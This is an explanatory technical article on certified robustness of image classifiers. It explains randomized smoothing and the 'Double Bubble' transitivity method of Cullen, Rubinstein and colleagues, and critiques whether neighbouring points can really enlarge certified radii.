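# Benjamin Rubinstein's work on certified robustness: transitivity and randomized smoothing

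## What is a certified radius, and how does randomized smoothing produce one?

Certified robustness is a branch of machine learning that seeks mathematical guarantees about how a classifier behaves when someone tampers with its input. A classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. Benjamin Rubinstein works on these guarantees at the University of Melbourne with Andrew Cullen, Sarah Erfani and Shijie Liu, and with Paul Montague of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. They have tried to make the guarantees cover larger changes to the input and, more recently, have asked how far anyone should rely on them.

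### Adversarial examples and certificates

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, usually on purpose, so that a classifier's prediction changes. If the input is a photograph, a person may not notice the difference. In the standard attack, the attacker computes which tiny change to each pixel would most weaken the current prediction, makes that change, and repeats until the predicted label changes. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), credits two teams, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, with finding this method independently in 2013. Attackers have since found methods that don't require access to the network's internals, often using fewer than 1,000 queries, and researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

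Defences have a poor record because most of them are designed against one particular attack. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) trace a typical cycle in *Position*. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels, dealt with attacks that took a single step. Attackers then switched to several smaller steps. Defenders responded with defensive distillation, which retrains a network on softened outputs, and attackers broke that too. NIST recounts that one team, led by Florian Tramèr, got past 13 published defences. The defender has to commit first, and the attacker then needs to find only one weakness. Later, stronger forms of adversarial training have held up fairly well, but failed attacks don't prove that a different attack would also fail.

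A certificate guarantees that the predicted class stays the same for every change to the input up to a stated size, called the certified radius. Size means Euclidean (L2) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at each pixel. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a change of size 1.0 could alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, ten pixels by 80 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each.

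If the nearest input with a different predicted class lies at distance r*, then any certified radius below r* is sound. A small certified radius may therefore mean that r* is small, or only that the method underestimates it. The certificate guarantees that the prediction stays the same within the radius, but not that it is correct, which is one reason the group later warned against mistaking certificates for security.

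The main alternative to randomized smoothing is bound propagation, which tracks the whole range of permitted inputs through the network layer by layer and checks whether another class could score highest. It needs more time and memory as the network grows. In the survey *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), such methods scale only to Tiny ImageNet, a cut-down version of the ImageNet photograph benchmark, while smoothing scales to ImageNet itself.

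### From noisy copies to a radius

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and predicts the class that comes out most often. It makes no assumptions about the network's internals. The procedure of Cohen and colleagues works as follows.

1. Make noisy copies of the input. For each copy, add to every coordinate (every colour value of every pixel) a random number from a Gaussian bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation of that curve is the noise level, σ.
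2. Run each copy through the ordinary network, the base classifier, and record the class.
3. Use a small first batch, 100 copies in their experiments, to guess which class is the most common.
4. Draw a large fresh batch, 100,000 copies in their experiments, and count how often the guessed class appears. Convert the count into a lower confidence bound on its class probability, meaning the chance that a noisy copy falls into that class.
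5. If the bound exceeds one half, compute a radius from it. Otherwise abstain.

The fresh batch matters. Picking the winner and estimating its share from the same votes would tilt the estimate upwards.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which is defined by the vote, and not to the underlying network, which may still be fragile. Training that network on noisy images also helps, because a network trained only on clean images will often misclassify the noisy copies. The noise is much larger than the certified radii, which are around 1. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise at σ = 0.5 typically has a total length of about 194.

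The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the input. If an attacker shifts the input, the whole cloud shifts by the same amount, and the old and new clouds overlap almost entirely as long as the shift is small compared with σ. The share of the cloud that falls into each class therefore cannot change much, whatever the network does, so a class with a large enough lead must still win the vote.

To turn the lead into a distance, let p0 be the probability of the most likely class and p1 that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's prediction cannot change within the radius

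R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p0) − Φ⁻¹(p1)).

This is the two-class radius. The function Φ⁻¹ takes a share of the area under the standard bell curve and gives the point with that share to its left. For example, 80% of the area lies to the left of the point about 0.84 standard deviations above the centre, so Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84. By symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.2) is about −0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero. As the share approaches 1, Φ⁻¹ grows without limit, but slowly, and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is only about 3.09.

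The simpler one-class radius needs only the winner's probability:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p0).

The one-class radius assumes the worst case, in which the runner-up has all the probability that the winner does not, so p1 = 1 − p0. With only two classes, the one-class and two-class formulas agree. With more classes, the one-class radius can be much smaller. Suppose σ = 0.5, the winner has probability 0.6, and the runner-up has 0.1. The two-class radius is then about 0.38 and the one-class radius about 0.13. The two-class radius requires a second statistical bound, an upper bound on p1. Cohen and colleagues used the one-class radius in their practical algorithm, while the Melbourne group works with the two-class radius.

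### The price of a finite sample

Nobody can compute the class probabilities of a large network exactly, so in practice the formulas use confidence bounds estimated from a finite number of noisy copies of the input. These bounds give an estimated radius, which is smaller than the exact radius that the true probabilities would give. The difference between the two radii is the sampling loss.

If σ = 0.5, p0 = 0.8 and p1 = 0.2, the exact radius is 0.25 × (0.84 + 0.84), or about 0.42. When 1,000 noisy copies split exactly 800 to 200, the one-sided 99.5% lower bound on p0, using the normal approximation, is 0.8 minus 2.58 standard errors, or about 0.767. The estimated radius is then 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.767), or about 0.365. With 10,000 copies in the same proportions, the bound rises to about 0.790 and the estimated radius to about 0.403.

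| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p0 | Estimated radius | Sampling loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.767 | 0.365 | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 0.790 | 0.403 | 0.018 |
| No limit (exact) | 0.800 | 0.421 | 0 |

For the same classifier, the loss is about 13% of the exact radius at 1,000 copies and about 4% at 10,000, so using ten times as many copies cuts the loss by a factor of roughly three. Using 1,000 copies is realistic. *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2022) used 1,000 samples for Tiny ImageNet and 1,500 for two smaller datasets.

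Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 1,000 copies land in the same class, we can conclude with 99.5% confidence only that the class probability is at least about 0.995, which gives a radius of about 1.28 at σ = 0.5. This limit applies even to a constant classifier, whose exact radius is infinite. The limit rises very slowly with more copies. Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of 4σ at 99.9% confidence takes roughly 100,000 samples.

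The confidence level is part of the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues allowed at most a 0.1% chance that their procedure returned a radius within which the smoothed classifier was not robust. When the system is in use, an attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the exact smoothed prediction, but may be able to push the top two classes so close together that a vote over few noisy copies is undecided and the system abstains.

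### Certified accuracy, and where smoothing stands now

A certified radius applies to one input, so researchers judge a whole classifier by its certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs it classifies correctly with a certified radius above a given value. Wrong predictions count as failures however large their radius, so a classifier cannot score well by giving every input the same answer. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0, choosing the best noise level for each radius.

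More noise increases the radius, since σ multiplies everything in the formula, but it also removes detail that the network needs. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured this effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They used a system designed by Nicholas Carlini and others, in which a diffusion model removes most of the noise before the network classifies the image. The table gives certified accuracy in percent.

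| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 4.9 |

The sampling ceiling causes the zeros. With the 10,000 copies and 99.9% confidence used here, no input can get a radius above about 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5.

Sun and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by using a second smoothed model to pick σ for each input. They must then also certify that the choice of σ stays constant near the input, and the final radius is the smaller of the radii certified for σ and for the prediction. On ImageNet the result looks like a compromise. Their tuned system has a certified accuracy of 48.0% at radius 1.0 and 17.0% at radius 2.0, while the Carlini system with σ fixed at 0.5 reaches 52.4% at radius 1.0 but certifies nothing at radius 2.0.

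Still, 52.4% at radius 1.0 is well above both the 37% of 2019 and the result of the best deterministic method. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build networks whose output never changes by more than the distance the input moves, a property called 1-Lipschitz, so a single run gives a radius without sampling. Their network, with two billion parameters, reaches 22.4% on ImageNet at the same radius. They object that smoothing's guarantee is unfit for security-critical uses because it is only probabilistic, and that thousands of runs per image are too many to be practical. The first objection seems weaker, since Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy barely changed when they varied the permitted chance of error.

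The objection that smoothing takes too much computation is harder to answer, and much of the newest work concerns it. On one modern graphics card, a standard certificate with 10,000 copies took Sun and colleagues about 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) consider even 2,000 runs per input too many for many deployments. They replace the certificate with a faster test, tuned on a set of unlabelled examples, which needs one run in addition to the 50 that determine the predicted class. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, 56% of inputs pass this test, compared with 70% for ordinary smoothing. The guarantee is also weaker. On average over many inputs, at most 5% will pass the test even though an attacker has flipped the prediction, but this does not firmly guarantee anything about an individual input. *RRISE* (2026)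 similarly reduces computation by using a surrogate model to infer the radius in one pass, and suits cases where many inputs share the same network and noise.

### The optimality theorem

Given all this expense, it would be good to get a larger radius out of the same votes. Cohen and colleagues proved that this is impossible if the votes at one point are all there is to go on. Take any change to the input longer than the two-class radius R. Then there exists some base classifier with exactly the stated class probabilities at the original input whose smoothed prediction changes. A method that reported a larger radius from p0 and p1 alone would therefore be wrong for at least one classifier. (The theorem requires that p0 and p1, or the bounds standing in for them, add up to no more than 1.)

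The proof constructs a worst-case classifier, which is easy to picture with two classes. A flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's direction divides the input space in two, and the classifier assigns everything on the near side to the winning class. For σ = 0.5 and p0 = 0.8, the boundary must lie 0.42 from the input for 80% of the noise cloud to fall on the near side. As the attacker moves towards the boundary, the winning class's share of the cloud drops as fast as it can for any classifier. The share is about 67% after a step of 0.2 and exactly one half at 0.42, beyond which the prediction flips. The formula therefore gives the exact distance to the nearest change of class for this classifier.

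Real networks do not have flat decision boundaries, so their smoothed versions may well be robust beyond R. The theorem allows this because it uses only the class probabilities at a single point and covers every classifier that shares them. Someone who knew enough about a particular network to rule out a flat boundary could in principle certify a larger radius. In 2022, Cullen and colleagues proposed using the certificates of neighbouring points as the extra information.

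## How does "Double Bubble" use neighbouring points, and what gains did it report?

Cullen and colleagues start from the fact that a certificate at one input covers a ball of inputs around it, and each point in that ball has its own certificate. If the certified balls around two points x1 and x2 overlap, both balls must share the same predicted class, because any point in the overlap has only one. This is the transitivity in the paper's title, and it means that an attacker who starts at x1 cannot change the prediction anywhere in either ball.

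The certified radius is the distance from x1 to the nearest point without a guarantee, so extending the safe region on one side does not increase the radius if the region stays as thin as before on the other. The paper has three constructions for moving that nearest point further away.

### One neighbouring ball

Single transitivity looks for a point x2 whose certified ball is so large that it contains the entire ball around x1. Let r1 and r2 be the two certified radii, and ‖x2 − x1‖ the distance between the points. The shortest way out of the larger ball from x1 is to walk directly away from x2. That walk starts at distance ‖x2 − x1‖ from the centre and ends at distance r2, so the new certified radius is

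r′ = r2 − ‖x2 − x1‖.

Suppose r1 = 0.40, and a point x2 at distance 0.10 has r2 = 0.52. Then r′ = 0.52 − 0.10 = 0.42, a gain of 5%. The neighbour's radius must exceed r1 by more than the distance between the points, so r2 = 0.50 would give no gain. The example relies on the paper's assumption that such neighbours exist.

The search does not have to find the best x2. Any point with r′ above r1 improves the certificate.

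### A second ball on the opposite side

The region now has one weakest spot, which is the point on the large ball's surface directly across from x2, at distance r′ from x1. Double transitivity covers that spot with another ball. Its centre, x3, lies on the line from x2 through x1, on the far side of x1 and at most r′ away from it. The nearest points without a guarantee are then the points where the surfaces of the two balls meet. If d2 and d3 are the distances from x1 to x2 and x3, and r3 is the certified radius at x3, the new radius is

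r″ = √[ (d2(r3² − d3²) + d3(r2² − d2²)) / (d2 + d3) ].

The method tries different positions for x3 along the line and keeps the largest r″.

If the example also includes a point x3 at distance 0.10 with r3 = 0.45, then r3² − d3² is 0.1925 and r2² − d2² is 0.2604. Because the two distances are equal, r″ is the square root of the average of these two values, or about 0.476, which is 19% more than the original 0.40. On its own, x3 would not help, since it certifies only 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35 around x1. It helps here because its ball reaches 0.55 from x1 on the side where the ball around x2 reaches only 0.42.

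Cullen and colleagues prove that this line is the best place for x3 if no other certified ball contains the ball around x3. Checking that condition would require searching every possible image, so in practice r″ may not be the largest radius available.

"Double Bubble" stops at two extra balls because increasing the radius further would take too many more. The balls' surfaces meet at two points in two dimensions, in a circle in three, and in a higher-dimensional version of that ring in higher dimensions. Every point on the ring is equally far from x1, so the radius grows only if new balls cover all of it. A single ball that did so would be best placed on the same line, which the method has already searched. Many smaller balls could cover the ring together, but the number needed grows exponentially with the dimension, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. For comparison, the authors cite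 the kissing number, which is how many equal balls can touch a central one without overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions, 240 in eight and 196,560 in 24.

The exponential growth is reason enough not to add more balls, but "Double Bubble" also argues, less convincingly, that the extra gain would be tiny. By its estimate, more balls would raise the radius from √(r′² + c²) to √(r′² + 9c²), where c is the radius of the ring. That change is small only if c is much smaller than r′, and in the example above c is about 0.44, slightly more than r′.

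### Cutting off impossible images

The method scales pixel values to between 0 and 1. Certified balls often extend beyond these limits, into regions that contain no valid images. This makes no difference for a ball centred on x1, because if a limit cuts off one side, the opposite side is just as close. The ball around x2 is off-centre as seen from x1, so only one point on its surface is nearest to x1. If that point is not a valid image, the attacker has to move further from x1.

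For each pixel k, let zk be whichever limit is closer to that pixel's value in x1. The distance from x1 to the nearest place where the ball's surface meets that limit is

r̂k = √[ (zk − x1,k)² + ( √(r2² − (zk − x2,k)²) − √(‖x2 − x1‖² − (x2,k − x1,k)²) )² ].

The boundary treatment uses the largest such distance among all pixels whose limit cuts through the ball. It needs no additional runs of the network.

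Suppose x1 and x2 from the example differ in a single pixel, which has value 0.2 in x1 and 0.3 in x2. At the nearest surface point, that pixel would have value 0.2 − 0.42 = −0.22, which is below the minimum of 0. The nearest valid surface points have value 0 there, and the formula puts them about 0.469 away, up from the original radius of 0.42.

However, the printed formula is missing a condition. If the pixel's value in x2 were 0.1 instead, its value at the nearest surface point would be 0.62. That point is a valid image, so the radius should stay at 0.42. The formula still returns 0.548 because it requires only that the limit cuts the ball. The idea is sound if the formula also requires the nearest surface point to lie beyond the limit.

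### Searching for a better neighbour

To find x2, the method climbs uphill from x1 in small steps.

1. Classify a batch of noisy copies of the current point and estimate its two-class radius.
2. If the class is correct, subtract the distance back to x1. The result is r′. Store it if it beats the best value so far.
3. Take a step in the direction in which r′ rises fastest. If the class is wrong, step the other way, back towards the correct class.
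4. After a fixed number of rounds, return the best r′.

The method keeps the ordinary certificate at x1 unless a round produces a larger one. Each round draws new noisy copies, so the reported radius is the largest of several random estimates, each with its own error.

Computing the confidence bounds unexpectedly took more than 95% of the running time on some Tiny ImageNet inputs, because many of the 200 classes received almost no votes. Cullen and colleagues therefore merged all classes with fewer than five votes into one, which made the radii slightly smaller.

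Step 3 needs a gradient, and vote counts do not have a useful one. If the input moves by a tiny amount, a noisy copy either stays in its class or jumps to another, with nothing in between. The paper has two ways around this. The "Full" method replaces the hard choice of a class with the Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth random approximation to it, so that software can compute the gradient through the whole network. The "Approximate" method leaves the network alone and differentiates the Gaussian curve instead. Its estimate of the gradient of the probability of class k is

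(1/(Nσ²)) × the sum of (xi − x) over all noisy copies xi that land in class k,

where N is the number of copies. The point x thus moves towards the copies that received the desired class. This works with ordinary votes and needs no access to the network's internals, but the estimate is noisy, and earlier work suggests that the noise grows with the dimension. It proved too noisy for placing x3, so both versions compute that gradient through the network.

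### The reported gains

Cullen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks, a standard and fairly small image classifier, on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. During training, they added one random draw of noise to each image per pass. They compared the ordinary two-class radius with the best of their own constructions. They used only 1,000 to 1,500 noisy copies per estimate, so sampling loss is much larger relative to each radius than in Cohen and colleagues' experiments.

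On Tiny ImageNet, more than 80% of inputs got a larger certificate. The average increase at σ = 0.5 was about 5%, the same as going from 0.40 to 0.42 in the example. The median increase grew roughly in line with σ because more inputs improved and each improved by more.

On MNIST, by contrast, none of the constructions improved the certificate for most inputs at noise levels below 0.5. The authors suggest that easy datasets leave less room for improvement, or that their first step was too large for these cases. They think harder datasets gain more because the network is less confident on them, so the runner-up class gets more votes, which help guide the search.

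This explanation does not fit all of their results. On MNIST at σ = 0.5, the method also did well at large radii, where the runner-up has hardly any votes. They attribute this to Φ⁻¹, which is very steep near 0 and 1 and so strengthens the gradient. But that steepness also means that a few votes more or fewer change the estimated radius a lot.

The choice of gradient made only a small difference to certified accuracy. The Full method usually gave larger percentage improvements, and the Approximate method gave consistently larger certificates only on MNIST. The Approximate method was also more sensitive to the size of the first step. Its results got worse when that step exceeded 0.01 on CIFAR-10, and at even smaller steps on Tiny ImageNet, while the Full method worked with steps up to 0.1. All the main experiments used 0.01.

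The paper gives no error bars. In the published version's checklist, Cullen and colleagues say the errors are negligible because each result averages over more than 1,000 samples. This reasonably addresses random variation between test images, but not variation between networks trained from different random starting points, or any error that shifts all the estimates in the same direction.

### Combining the method with MACER

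All of these gains come at test time, from a network that is already trained. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) instead trains the network to have larger certified radii, by adding a penalty to the usual training objective. The penalty applies to every training image that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly but with a radius below a chosen target, and it grows with the shortfall. Since votes have no useful gradient, MACER averages the network's class scores over several noisy copies of each image (16 on CIFAR-10) and computes the radius from those averages. Without the cut-off at the target, the steepness of Φ⁻¹ would make the gradients explode.

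On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, MACER raised the average certified radius by 34%, from 0.416 to 0.556, and increased training time from 1.3 hours to 61.6. On ImageNet at the same noise level, it raised the radius by 16%, from 0.470 to 0.544, and roughly doubled training time, from 54 hours to 118. Cullen and colleagues describe MACER as adding 10–20% to the radius and taking more than ten times as long to train, which combines the ImageNet gain with the CIFAR-10 training time.

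"Double Bubble" then applied its constructions to CIFAR-10 networks trained with MACER and reported a gain of about four percentage points, though the paper is inconsistent about what increased. The abstract says it was the certified radius, while the conclusion says it was the proportion of inputs certified at a given radius. The conclusion is probably right, because a radius is a distance, which isn't normally measured in percentage points, and the accompanying graph plots the proportion certified against the radius. On that reading, if 40% of inputs were certified at some radius before, about 44% would be afterwards. MACER's own effect is larger. At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, Zhai and colleagues used it to raise certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 23% to 38%.

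"Double Bubble" attributes the better result to MACER also smoothing the network's behaviour around each input, which makes good neighbours easier to find.

### Running time and stated limits

The search repeats the whole certification procedure at every step, so it takes much longer than computing an ordinary certificate. The table gives the average time per input in seconds, with 1,000 noisy copies per estimate. The boundary treatment takes about as long as single transitivity.

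| Dataset | Baseline | Single, Approximate | Double, Approximate | Single, Full | Double, Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.08 | 0.66 | 2.94 | 2.17 | 3.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 3.83 | 2.08 | 4.62 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.12 | 1.13 | 5.61 | 2.87 | 7.95 |

Cullen and colleagues say the Approximate gradient cuts the time by a factor of more than four, but by their own times for single transitivity, the factor is between 2.5 and 3.3.

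On Tiny ImageNet, the new methods take between 9 and 66 times as long as the baseline. "Double Bubble" compares them using the same number of copies per estimate, not the same total running time. Ordinary certification could use the extra time to sample more copies. In the earlier example of sampling loss, ten times as many copies raised the estimated radius by about 10%.

The authors accept that the computation required could be a problem in some settings, but consider it manageable, especially where a person reviews each decision anyway. They suggest using fewer copies during the search, or reusing the same copies from one step to the next. They also say their method needs far less training time and fewer changes to the training code than bound propagation.

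The authors tested only Euclidean distance, although the geometric idea extends to other measures of distance. Their case for larger certificates also assumes, as they acknowledge, that a model becomes harder to attack in proportion to the size of its certificates. They note that stronger certificates could make it harder for people to protect themselves with adversarial changes, for instance by altering their writing so that software cannot identify them as the author. They judge that the benefits clearly outweigh this harm.

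## Can neighbouring points really enlarge the certified radius?

Single transitivity helps only if the neighbour's radius exceeds the original point's radius, r1, by more than the distance between the two points. Cullen and colleagues assumed that such neighbours exist. A 2019 lemma shows that they cannot exist when the radii are exact, so the gains Cullen and colleagues measured must have another source.

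### How fast a radius can grow

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved the lemma in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Take any class, let p(x) be its class probability at x, and define

g(x) = σΦ⁻¹(p(x)).

This function is 1-Lipschitz, so moving the input by 0.1 changes g by at most 0.1. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) gave a separate proof in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, a paper on protecting the heat maps that show which pixels influenced a prediction.

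The lemma holds for every base classifier because the worst case is again the flat boundary from the optimality theorem. In that case, g is the distance to the boundary, so moving the input 0.1 towards the boundary reduces g by 0.1.

Salman and colleagues used the lemma to rederive the two-class radius. To flip the prediction, an attacker has to close the gap between g for the top class and g for the runner-up. Moving the input a distance d lowers the first by at most d and raises the second by at most d, so the attacker must move it at least half the gap.

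They applied this to one point at a time. Applying it to two points gives a further result, which is a deduction from their lemma and not something they state. The exact two-class radius is half the gap between the two values of g. Moving from x1 to x2 changes the winner's g by at most the distance between them. The same limit applies to the runner-up's g, even if a different class takes over as runner-up, because the largest of several 1-Lipschitz functions is also 1-Lipschitz. The gap therefore changes by at most twice the distance, and the radius by at most the distance itself:

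r2 ≤ r1 + ‖x2 − x1‖.

Subtracting the distance from both sides gives r′ ≤ r1. Single transitivity cannot beat the exact radius at x1, whichever neighbour the search finds.

The earlier example had r1 = 0.40 and a neighbour at distance 0.10 with r2 = 0.52. These cannot both be exact radii, because the neighbour's exact radius can be at most 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, so r′ is at most 0.40 and there is no gain. The formula for r′ is still correct, but one exact ball can contain another only if their surfaces touch, and then r′ equals r1.

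"Double Bubble" cites Salman and colleagues' paper, partly for its gradient formula, but does not mention the lemma. Later papers have relied on the lemma, such as *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023), which uses it to combine classifiers smoothed at several noise levels. Later papers, including *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024), also cite "Double Bubble", but a critique along these lines, or a reply from the authors, is not easy to find.

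### What the experiments measured

The experiments compared estimated radii, which are smaller than exact ones, so the estimates can increase without contradicting the lemma. If every confidence bound holds, the estimated radius at x2 is no larger than the exact one, and the estimated r′ is no larger than the exact r1. So r′ is a valid certificate, but it can only recover some of the radius lost to sampling at x1. With 1,000 copies, σ = 0.5 and p0 = 0.8, that loss was 13% of the exact radius, more than the reported average gain of about 5%.

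A neighbour can make up some of this loss by chance, because the search keeps the largest of several random estimates. In the same example, the estimated radius averages 0.365, with a standard deviation of about 0.022 between batches. A search that stayed at x1 and kept the largest estimate from three batches would therefore report a radius about 5% larger on average. With five batches, at least one of the later four would give a larger estimate than the first about 80% of the time.

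Cullen and colleagues report a larger certified radius for more than 80% of Tiny ImageNet inputs. Given the similarity, gains of this size are not evidence of a larger exact radius. The similarity doesn't prove that luck produced their results, since the real search moves away from x1 and has to subtract the distance it moved.

Sampling loss would also explain some of the patterns in their results, because it matters more when the network is less confident. At p0 = 0.6, the exact radius is 0.127 and the estimated radius is about 0.076, a loss of 40%. That fits the larger gains on harder datasets and at higher noise levels. If every copy lands in one class, the estimate is already at its maximum. A neighbour's estimate has the same maximum, and the distance to the neighbour is subtracted from it, so the neighbour cannot enlarge the radius. This may be why most MNIST inputs did not improve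 at low noise.

Keeping the best of several estimates also weakens the guarantee. If each estimate has a 0.5% chance of being too large, the chance that at least one of M estimates is too large can be up to M times 0.5%, and choosing the largest makes picking an overestimate more likely. The paper does not give M, the confidence level or any correction for repeated estimates. Its running times suggest that M is roughly nine, because single transitivity with the Approximate gradient takes 8 to 9.5 times as long as an ordinary certificate. A nominal risk of 0.5% could then be as high as 4.5%. The actual figure depends on the settings in the released code.

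The standard correction divides the permitted chance of error among the estimates. Levine, Singla and Feizi do this when they bound every pixel of a heat map at once. Another solution is to use the search only to choose x2 and then certify it with a fresh batch of samples, as Cohen and colleagues do for the winning class.

The experiments lack a control that uses the same total number of copies at x1. The table gives the calculation for the example, assuming that all batches are drawn at x1.

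| Procedure at x1 | Total copies | Average radius | Highest chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One batch | 1,000 | 0.365 | 0.5% |
| Best of three batches | 3,000 | 0.384 | 1.5% |
| Best of nine batches | 9,000 | 0.398 | 4.5% |
| Best of nine, corrected | 9,000 | 0.384 | 0.5% |
| One large batch | 9,000 | 0.402 | 0.5% |
| Exact radius | No limit | 0.421 | 0 |

The single large batch gives the largest radius of the five sampling procedures and keeps the original guarantee. As the batch grows, its radius approaches the exact one, which single transitivity can never exceed, so single transitivity is unlikely to give a larger radius in a fair comparison. Repeating the experiments with much larger batches would also help show which gains are real, because those that come from sampling loss would shrink.

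Such comparisons are feasible. In *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) compared their new certificate with the ordinary one, using the same number of copies (200,000 on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet) and the same 0.1% chance of error for both.

### When the nearest danger is not a valid image

The boundary treatment can produce a real gain because it uses the fact that an attacker can only submit valid images, which the lemma does not take into account. With r2 in the earlier single-pixel example changed to 0.50, the most that the lemma allows, the boundary treatment still raises the certificate from 0.40 to about 0.447, a gain of 12%, even though both radii are exact.

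However, the printed formula lacks the condition that the nearest surface point must lie outside the valid range. The resulting error can even come from a pixel that is the same in x1 and x2. For example, the two-pixel image x1 = (0.45, 0.9) is 0.1 from its neighbour x2 = (0.55, 0.9), so r2 = 0.3 gives r′ = 0.2. The nearest surface point, (0.25, 0.9), is a valid image, so the certificate should stay at 0.2.

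The formula gives a larger value. The first pixel's nearer limit is 0, which is 0.55 from x2 and too far away to cut the ball. The second pixel's limit is 1, only 0.1 away, and it does cut the ball. The formula then returns

√[ 0.1² + (√(0.3² − 0.1²) − 0.1)² ] ≈ 0.208.

This certificate extends past (0.25, 0.9), beyond which neither ball used in the calculation guarantees anything. If the second pixel is 0.7 instead of 0.9 in both images, the formula returns 0.316, which exceeds even r2. Since the formula takes the largest value over all pixels, and a photograph has thousands of pixels in many shades, it could often overstate the radius if the experiments used it as printed.

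With the missing condition added, the gain would usually be small. Suppose x1 and x2 differ by the same small amount in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. If r2 = 0.50 and the distance between x1 and x2 is 0.10, a completely black pixel in x1 raises the certified radius only from 0.40 to about 0.40001. A substantial gain requires a neighbour that differs from x1 mainly in a few pixels near their minimum or maximum values.

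### What two neighbours can do that one cannot

With only two classes, no sound method can enlarge the exact radius using only the class probabilities at x1 and one neighbour, which is a stronger result than the failure of single transitivity. For example, if r1 = 0.40 and a neighbour at distance 0.10 has radius 0.45, a flat boundary can be tilted so that it lies 0.40 from x1 and 0.45 from the neighbour. A classifier with this boundary matches both measurements, and its prediction changes at exactly 0.40 from x1. The lemma guarantees that such a tilt always exists when the input has at least two dimensions.

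Two neighbours on opposite sides of x1 are different. If the boundary is flat, moving away from it adds exactly as much to the radius as moving the same distance in the opposite direction removes. If the measurements do not balance like this, the boundary cannot be flat, and a larger radius may be possible. Double transitivity places x2 and x3 on opposite sides, so the lemma does not rule out a gain. Putting the largest values it allows into the formula for r″ gives

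r″ ≤ √[ r1² + 4 r1 d2 d3 / (d2 + d3) ].

For r1 = 0.40 and both distances equal to 0.10, this limit is 0.49. The true limit must be lower, because reaching 0.49 would require the radius to grow at the maximum rate in both directions from x1, and smoothed class probabilities change too gradually for that.

Neighbouring points can enlarge the certified radius in some cases. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the wrong class occupies only a flat slab between 0.975 and 1.383 from x1. The exact radius at x1 is 1.000. A point 0.5 further from the slab has radius 1.483, and a point 0.5 closer has radius 0.558. Combining these two balls gives r″ = 1.003, a gain of 0.3%. Other classifiers may allow a larger gain. The method as described would miss this gain because it first chooses x2 to maximise r′. Here r′ is 1.483 − 0.5 = 0.983, which is worse than staying at x1.

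The search for x3 also uses repeated noisy estimates, so double transitivity needs the same correction and the same control as single transitivity.

### Other ways to use extra information

"Double Bubble" calculates each ball separately, assuming the worst possible classifier for that point, and then combines the balls. This loses information because the worst classifier for x2 may be inconsistent with the votes at x1. Mohapatra and colleagues instead consider all classifiers that match every measurement and certify only the changes that are safe for all of them. Each additional measurement rules out some classifiers, so the certified region stays the same or grows.

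They also measure the gradient of the class probability at x1. A flat boundary produces the largest possible gradient, so a smaller gradient rules it out. The worst remaining classifier has the correct class in a slab between two flat boundaries. With σ = 0.5 and p0 = 0.6, a gradient of exactly zero would raise the one-class radius from 0.13 to about 0.34. Levine, Kumar and colleagues independently derived the same certificate in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020).

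Real inputs gain much less. With equal numbers of copies, Mohapatra and colleagues found only marginal improvements for ordinary Euclidean distance, though they did better when the attacker could change only one colour channel. They calculate that estimating the full gradient would take about 10 billion copies for a CIFAR-10 image, so they estimate only its length. Levine and colleagues prove that no larger certificate is possible from the class probability and gradient alone.

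Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, add a second kind of noise instead. They measure the class probability under the original noise and under a second distribution, such as a version that excludes noise above a certain length. They then look for the worst classifier that matches both results. In a two-class problem, the right second distribution would be enough to find the true distance to the nearest change of class, but choosing it would require knowing exactly which inputs the neural network assigns to each class, which is unrealistic.

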